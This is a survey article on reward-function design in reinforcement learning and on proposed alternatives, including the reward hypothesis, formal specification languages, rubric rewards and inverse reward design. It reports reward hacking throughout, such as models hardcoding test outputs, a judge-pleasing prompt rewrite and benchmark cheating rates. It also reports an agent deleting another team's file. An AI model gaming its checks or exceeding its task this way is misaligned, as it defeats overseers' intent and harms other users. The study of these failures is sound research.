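# Alternatives to hand-specified reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

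## What a reward function does and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind coding assistants in this way. Often a person writes the reward function by hand, as a formula or a short program, and these formulas leave out things that matter. An agent trained hard to maximise such a function can end up doing something that nobody wanted. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to give an agent its objective, and the case for each depends on exactly how hand-written reward functions fail.

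### How an agent learns from reward

A beginner's tutorial, *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), uses the example of a robot on a single row of cells. The robot is the agent and the row is its environment. The robot's position is the state, and in every state it has two actions, left and right. A designer who wants it to reach a certain cell might set a positive reward for arriving and a penalty for moves that lead away or waste time. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In this example, the policy gives the probabilities of going left and right from each cell.

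The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP): the states, the actions, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out the loop that runs on top of it. The agent observes the state and acts, the environment moves to a new state according to those probabilities, and the agent receives a reward. Many rounds of this produce a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, which the discounted return adds up:

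G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Suppose a robot's target is three cells to its right, arriving earns 10, every other move earns −1, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight there gives a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Stepping left first and then turning around gives about 3.1.

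The environment and the policy can both be random, so the same policy may earn different returns on different runs. The agent therefore aims to maximize expected return, the average over those runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this goal as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, the classical rule for choosing under uncertainty.

The designer's intention affects this loop only through the rewards. Suppose a less careful designer gives the robot 1 for every move to the right and 0 for every move to the left, and ends the run at the target. The straight walk now returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Alternating right and left forever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so a robot that learns to maximize its return never reaches the target.

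### From game scores to unit tests

A hand-specified reward is an explicit rule written by a person, such as a game score. In robotics the rule is usually a formula over sensor or simulator readings, and it is easy to get wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. To rule that out, the formula would also have had to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

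For language models, the hand-written reward is often a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output, or a checker that compares the final answer to a math problem with the correct one. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The main alternative is a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the score.

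Programmatic checks such as unit tests are narrow, though they seem harder to fool than a model of human taste because a confident tone doesn't affect their results. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the equivalent in coding, where models pass the tests by writing the expected outputs directly into the program instead of solving the general problem.

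### The boat race

The standard historical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the video game CoastRunners. Players understand the game as a boat race, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race and added the game to an internal racing benchmark.

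The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward along the way so that it doesn't have to reach the goal by luck. Shaping can change which policy is best, as the points for moving right did for the robot. "Potential-based" shaping is a known safe form, in which each place has a fixed value and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. Without discounting, a loop then earns no shaping reward because the gains and losses cancel out.

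For someone testing learning algorithms, the boat was a success because it found a better solution to the problem as stated. A weaker algorithm might never have found the lagoon and might have driven something closer to a race. A given flaw in the reward can therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is what the designer wants, written as a function, and the proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the agent trains on. Nobody has the true reward in practice. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealisation that researchers approximate with independent tests or expert review, which are also imperfect.

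Reward misspecification means any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward that can change which policy is best. If an agent makes a single choice, adding a constant to the true reward is harmless because the ranking of the options stays the same. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* cites a 2022 classification of harmful differences by Pan and colleagues. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as the time people spend commuting with the average speed of cars. An error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, for example on motorways but not on side streets.

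Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the true one. For coding agents, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The narrower term over-optimisation refers to the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward. Reward hacking can occur without over-optimisation. Wahi reports a system that rewrote its own instructions to score better with a judging model. One rewrite raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision at finding defects did not change.

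Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, underlies both terms. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens with learned rewards. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the agent towards unusual outputs. The evaluator was trained on few examples of these, and its scores for them depend on superficial features.

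Skalse and colleagues called a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, they proved that over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair is hackable unless one function is constant or, trivially, both rank all policies the same way. This is roughly because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions are not constant and do not increase in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

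The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because a single bad change of policy is enough for hackability. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the policy that optimisation actually produces performs well, badly or catastrophically.

### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned one

An agent can also fail when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It earned positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went in a wrong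 order. The agent followed that partner too and did worse than if it had stood still, accumulating negative reward even though it could observe that reward.

The agent could still get around obstacles, but the intended goal had not carried over. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so both had earned the same reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler case in which an agent earns reward if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been.

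The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this failure as separate from misspecification because it can occur even when the reward is perfectly specified. More varied training might have helped the sphere-visiting agent, but rewriting the reward formula would not have. Varied training did help in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. An agent trained on short episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, went back to collecting apples. Both faults can occur in one system, and researchers also disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue the reward itself.

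### How often current agents cheat

Ten years after the boat race, commercial AI agents still do this sort of thing, at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports several of the rates below and adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

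| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

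The ranking near the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Gray Swan also counts more than fooling a scorer as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agents had already been trained, so we can't tell from the rates which flaw in which training reward led to the cheating.

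Cheating rates also depend on what agents are told about how their work is checked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, with no teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a low rate on one company's scenarios may not hold in other tests.

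### Five outcomes

Real systems are too large for anyone to list every outcome and its true reward, but Wahi gives an example small enough to do so. An agent's action has one of five outcomes, a to e. The base distribution, the trusted starting point before any optimisation, assigns each outcome a probability.

| Outcome | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
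| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that draws from the base distribution earns an expected true reward of 0.15 + 0.144 + 0.014 + 0.0005 = 0.3085. The proxy seems accurate at this point, since its expected value is 0.3002 and it correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of the samples a designer would see. Its errors are in d and e, and e appears on average once in 200 draws.

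An agent that maximises the proxy picks e every time. It earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.1, which is less than a third of the true reward from random drawing and a ninth of the true reward from c. Over-optimisation also occurs if an agent that already picks c every time moves one percentage point of probability from c to d, which raises the expected proxy reward by 0.0012 and lowers the expected true reward by 0.005. Milder optimisation from the base does better than random drawing or full maximisation, at least at first. The numbers are invented, and a proxy could just as well have its worst error on a common outcome, where a designer would be more likely to notice it.

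### What the proposals change

Defenders of written rewards would keep the proxy column in this table and correct the entries for d and e. Other researchers would change where the score comes from. Some would infer it, treating the proxy column as evidence of what the designer meant. Others would compute it from the novelty or variety of the agent's own experience, or make it a measure of how much people remain able to do. A different group would keep the score and change how the agent uses it. The agent might settle for a good enough expected result, aim for a chosen spread of outcomes instead of a maximum, or test each action against altered objectives before taking it. Advocates of approval and imitation would score the action itself, rewarding the agent if an overseer endorses the action or a person would have taken it, whatever the outcome.

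## The case for keeping a written reward function

Defenders of written reward functions argue that any sufficiently coherent goal can be expressed as a single number to maximise, so a bad reward function is a drafting error, not a flaw in the format. They also argue that people can read, test and fix a formula much more easily than an objective that exists only in a neural network's weights. The second argument is stronger, although a readable reward function can still teach an agent the wrong thing.

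### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put the theoretical claim in its best-known form in 2004. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Chance affects what happens, so the preferences must also cover gambles between histories. They then need to meet five conditions:

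- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A beats B, then a coin flip between A and C beats the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

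The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function u over whole histories whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. The designer can then set the reward at each step to whatever that step adds to u, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The fifth condition removes that dependence and gives a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. With all five in place, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

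u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the discounted return again, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The theorem runs in both directions: preferences that break any of the five conditions have no such representation. Bowling and colleagues also formalised it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from whether they can state it coherently. That seems right, but the conditions are still hard for a designer to meet. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness in particular. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice have no common measure, and it is hard to say how to weigh a walk on the beach against breakfast.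 Anyone who writes a reward function covering both has set their relative value, deliberately or not. Abel and colleagues would keep reward as one language for goals and have designers learn what it rules out.

### Reading, testing and correcting a reward

Engineers can check a written reward function before training, which is useful even if the reward hypothesis isn't true of every goal. An engineer who reads the Lego-stacking formula can spot the missing conditions and add them. Anyone could have found the fault in the boat race's reward by scoring two imaginary runs by hand, one that finished the course and one that circled the lagoon.

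For small environments that the designer knows completely, part of the work of writing a reward function can be automated. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either returns a reward function that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. The algorithm computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves a linear program for rewards that give the acceptable policies a higher expected return. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

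One test used a small grid with a goal cell, a fire cell and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies, while the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

A harder problem for defenders is that almost all written rewards score only what is visible from outside the agent. The blog post *Reward Function Design* calls such rewards "behaviorist" and notes that, in practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying. Rewording the formula doesn't help if it never receives the relevant information. The post proposes keeping a reward function but giving it some reading of the agent's internal state as an input. Its main evidence that this could work is human social instinct, which the author thinks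 operates in roughly that way. The author does not claim to have a finished design.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and raises a red or a blue flag on each visit. The designer will accept red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task, with two states and two actions.

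Let the rewards for red and blue be x₁ and x₂ in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ in the second. Because the robot alternates between rooms, each policy's return is its first-room reward plus γ times its second-room reward, multiplied by a constant that is the same for all policies. Leaving out the constant, the returns are:

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | x₁ + γy₂ |
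| Blue | Red | Yes | x₂ + γy₁ |
| Red | Red | No | x₁ + γy₁ |
| Blue | Blue | No | x₂ + γy₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. For both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger than the second, so no choice of the four rewards can produce that ranking.

The task violates temporal γ-indifference, one of the five conditions, which allows a shared first step to shrink the difference between two futures but not to reverse it. In this task, blue is the better continuation after a red flag in the first room, but red is better after a blue flag.

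Ordinary tasks can fail in this way too. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must then stick to it. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function.

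### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

How much these results matter depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if the task is one particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best one. Markov rewards mostly fail this test for three common kinds of task.

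A single Markov reward cannot express some tasks with several objectives. A designer might want a driverless taxi to be safe, punctual and economical, with a separate reward for each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Outside degenerate cases, this excludes putting safety strictly first, improving whichever score is worst, and maximising one score subject to a minimum on another. For example, if the goal is to improve the worst score and the agent can collect a unit of either of two rewards, the better choice depends on which one it has less of so far, which a Markov reward does not record.

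For a similar reason, a Markov reward usually cannot express caution about risk. A policy that yields 11 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 5.5, so a standard agent chooses it over a certain 5. Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one total is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The curve preserves the order but does more than rescale and shift, so no Markov reward can reproduce the curved total across all conceivable runs. Some environments allow exceptions, such as those that branch like a tree and never return to an earlier state, but the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to exploit them.

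Skalse and Abate call the third kind "modal" because it concerns what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise them. But the list changes with the environment, so no ordinary reward is right in all of them. Having to map the environment first defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unmapped environments. Such instructions matter for safety, because an agent that stays out of risky states has some margin for error if its training simulator was slightly wrong.

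### Logic, memory and several rewards at once

Researchers have developed other formal languages for objectives, but each also has gaps. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of these languages and proves, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy rankings that the other can. The table lists five of the more practical ones.

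| Formalism | What the designer writes | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each step, summed with discounting | Different flags in the two rooms |
| Reward machine | Several Markov rewards and a finite memory that switches between them | A rule under which any recurring risk of entering a state, however small, counts as total failure |
| Linear temporal logic | A formula, built from words such as "always" and "eventually", that is true or false of a whole run | A strict ranking of three fixed policies in an environment without chance |
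| Limit-average reward | A number for each step, averaged over unlimited time | A preference about what happens only at the start |
| Multi-objective reward | Several Markov rewards and a formula that combines their expected totals | Some strict orders of priority |

The entry for reward machines follows from continuity, meaning that a tiny change in a policy can change its score only by a tiny amount. Temporal logic lacks this property. Under the formula "always stay out of the fire", a policy that never enters the fire scores 1, but a policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of entering at each step scores 0, because over an endless run it is certain to enter eventually. The drawback of this strictness is that temporal logic cannot rank one success above another.

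Designers can also use multi-objective formulas to set a threshold, such as "reach the goal with at least 50% probability, and more earns nothing extra". This is similar to the idea behind aspiration sets, which are ranges of acceptable expected results. However, to get the full expressive power of multi-objective formulas, the designer may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 rewards for ten states and four actions.

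Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, though they did not study this. Most training algorithms are designed for Markov rewards, so it is reasonable to start with one.

Defenders can answer several of the counterexamples by giving the agent a richer state. In the flag task, the state could include the colour of the last flag, and the reward could be 1 whenever the new flag differs from it. A reward machine with a few memory states would also work. Bowling and colleagues note that a similar extension works for an agent that must weigh its average reward against the variance, because the state can record the reward received so far.

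The difficulty of learning from a written reward function depends on how much the agent must remember. A reward based on the complete history can represent any preferences that satisfy the first four conditions. But with ten possible observation–action pairs per step, there are 10²⁰ different histories of 20 steps, so learning from rewards attached to individual histories is infeasible. A short memory avoids this problem, provided the designer knows in advance which facts to remember.

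Adding memory cannot repair some objectives because they violate the earlier conditions. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected speed score subject to an expected safety score of at least 0. With invented numbers, plan A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 3 and −1, and plan C scores 0 and 1. The designer prefers A to B because B is not safe enough. If a fair coin toss decides between A and C, the expected scores are 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety. If it decides between B and C, they are 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures are safe enough, so the designer now prefers the one with B because it is faster. This reversal violates the independence condition. Engineers often write constraints like this, although a defender of reward functions can call them irrational. More memory does not settle modal tasks either, since they require knowledge of what could happen next.

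### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

Most failures of written rewards have a more ordinary cause than a goal that can't be expressed as a reward. The cause is often reward shaping, which rewards the agent for intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example with only three states.

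The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. If ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its total reward is 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

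Suppose the designer replaces the cost of the intermediate state with a reward of 5 to encourage the agent. The full cycle then earns a proxy reward of 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state, roughly 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

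The trap arises when the agent can reach the valuable state only rarely and can occupy a promising but worthless state without limit. Both conditions held in the boat race and in a 1998 experiment where an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles. Learned rewards can fail in the same way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward model learned from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung, because the model had come to reward progress.

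Sutton, whose hypothesis is the starting point for the defence, warned about this failure in his textbook with Andrew Barto, which advises that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how. When that is impractical, designers can use potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning and preserves the ranking of policies. Both approaches keep a written reward, so the failure is more an argument against careless drafting than against written rewards.

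### What non-experts write

If means and ends are easy to confuse, people without training might do better by describing the final state they want. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 30 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and keep its battery charged.

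Half of the participants watched a video of the behaviour and then specified it as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts held. Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. Participants often included facts from the middle of the task in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had to put the suitcase down by the end.

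The advantage for rewards disappeared in two variants of the study. In one, with five people, new videos highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In the other, with 15 people, both figures were 67%. The other half of the original participants picked which of three videos matched a given specification, and they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. These rewards were therefore about as readable as goals, but they were more tiring to write. Participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, took about 80% longer on rewards, and mostly said they preferred goals.

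Rani and colleagues call the results preliminary. Participants could easily list every relevant fact, chance played no part, and the agents could not get stuck in loops. Ruling out loops matters most here, because they are the main danger of rewarding intermediate steps. Many participants gave scores to more facts and actions than necessary and still got the right behaviour, which might not have happened in an environment like Marklund and colleagues' example.

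### Checklists that pay most for the easiest items

For tasks with no unit test or answer key, such as medical advice, developers of language models now write rewards in ordinary prose as a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. Another language model, the judge, marks each item, and the reward is usually the weighted sum of the marks. Defenders of written rewards consider this practical because a person can see exactly which items earned the points.

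*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics of this kind. The model's score on rubrics like those used in training (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

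The cause is that the reward adds up points for separate checklist items. Telling a patient to stay hydrated can add as much as correctly deciding how urgent the case is, and it is much easier for the model to do. Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases revealed this incentive before any training. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

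The proposed fix, ProRubric, puts related items into a few groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every item in it. A group also earns nothing if the answer triggers a failure clause, for instance by delaying urgent care. This shifts the incentive from meeting isolated easy items to completing groups. Suppose a group has three items worth one point each, and the model meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third item then adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points on average, compared with 1 under a plain sum. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the third adds 2.43 points.

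| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The comparison supports the researchers' diagnosis, since regrouping the same items helped and shortening the answers hardly helped. It also suggests that better drafting is not enough. The best of these rewards recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness, partly because ProRubric still adds up the groups and so still rewards extra material. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Language models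 scored the answers on both measures, and no clinicians rated the trained model's answers.

### Writing a reward without running the agent

People usually correct a reward function by training an agent, watching what it does and revising the function. That is too slow or dangerous if the agent doses insulin or sets lockdown rules. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that produces a reward function before the agent has taken a step.

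One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they choose a few measurable features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The models write each feature as a short Python function and estimate the range of values it could take. The method then draws imaginary outcomes from those ranges and collects judgments about which of two is better, using pairs that differ in at most two features and whose ranking is still uncertain. It computes a weight for each feature from these judgments. The weights come from preferences, as in other methods that repair or infer a reward, but the result is a short formula that a person can read and edit.

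The study compared EARS with asking a language model to write the reward directly. It scored each reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the ranking under a known true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. On an insulin task that put health risks first, direct prompting scored 0.21, even with a description of the objective more detailed than a real stakeholder could be expected to give. EARS scored 0.84 when a language model answered the comparisons using the same description. On one version of a traffic task with a more realistic description, however, direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS about 0.

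EARS uses a weighted sum of features, so the limits that Skalse and Abate proved for several objectives still apply. It cannot put safety strictly ahead of cost unless someone builds that priority into a feature. The experiments also used no human judges. Real stakeholders would have to compare imagined outcomes, some of them physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can do that reliably.

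## Treating the written reward as evidence about the goal

An agent normally treats its reward formula as the definition of its goal. Some researchers instead have the agent treat the formula as evidence about the goal, written by a fallible person with particular situations in mind. The agent combines this with other evidence, such as people's comparisons of its behaviour, and stays uncertain about what the evidence doesn't settle. Someone still writes a formula, so the approach keeps part of what defenders of written rewards value, but the agent becomes careful in situations where nobody has tested the formula.

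### Reading a formula in its setting

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter only dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her formula doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight in.

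Alice chose a formula that worked well in the setting she had in mind, which had no lava. A formula with a huge penalty for lava, or a bonus for it, would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer from her choice whether she wants it to avoid lava. People similarly interpret speech by considering what else the speaker could have said. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

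To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Work out how an agent following the written formula would behave in the training environment, and record the average total of each feature as a list φ̃.
2. For each candidate list of true weights w, compute how likely a designer with those goals would be to write this formula: P(formula | w) = exp(α w·φ̃) / Z(w). Here w·φ̃ is the true reward that the behaviour would earn, and α is higher for a more skilled designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every formula the designer could have written.
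3. Multiply by the prior, the probability that each candidate had before anyone saw the formula, and rescale. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over true rewards.
4. Draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route whose worst score among them is highest.

No behaviour in the training environment touches lava, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its posterior is as wide as its prior.

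The last step, comparing routes by their worst case, protects the robot. Suppose a direct route takes six steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. Each step loses 1 point, and lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. The direct route then scores −26, −6 or +14, which averages −6, and the detour always scores −10. A robot that maximised the average would drive through the lava, but one that compared worst cases would take the detour, which scores 16 points higher. The candidate rewards here are guesses at the true reward, unlike the auxiliary rewards that other methods use only to measure what an action makes easier or harder.

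Z(w) is hard to compute because each alternative formula requires solving another planning problem. One shortcut is to sample a few alternatives. Another is to pretend that the designer gave α demonstrations of the behaviour in step 1 and apply inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way of inferring a reward from someone's actions.

### The lava experiments

The researchers tested the method on grid maps and measured how often the agent stepped on lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. When each type of terrain had its own feature, an agent using inverse reward design avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally.

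It also helped with a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written formula did not settle which sensor mattered, so the cautious agent went to the target that both sensors identified.

A harder version removed the lava feature. The agent received 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The cautious agent still avoided most of the lava. All methods did much worse when the numbers first passed through a classifier that had labels for only the three familiar terrains, because it could label a lava cell as a target.

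These worlds are small, and the agent has to solve a full planning problem as part of its inference. The worst-case rule also makes it avoid everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer. Their model also assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent, although a real designer may make the same kind of mistake throughout a formula.

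### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most common way to ask people is to show them two pieces of behaviour and record which they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard method for language models. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

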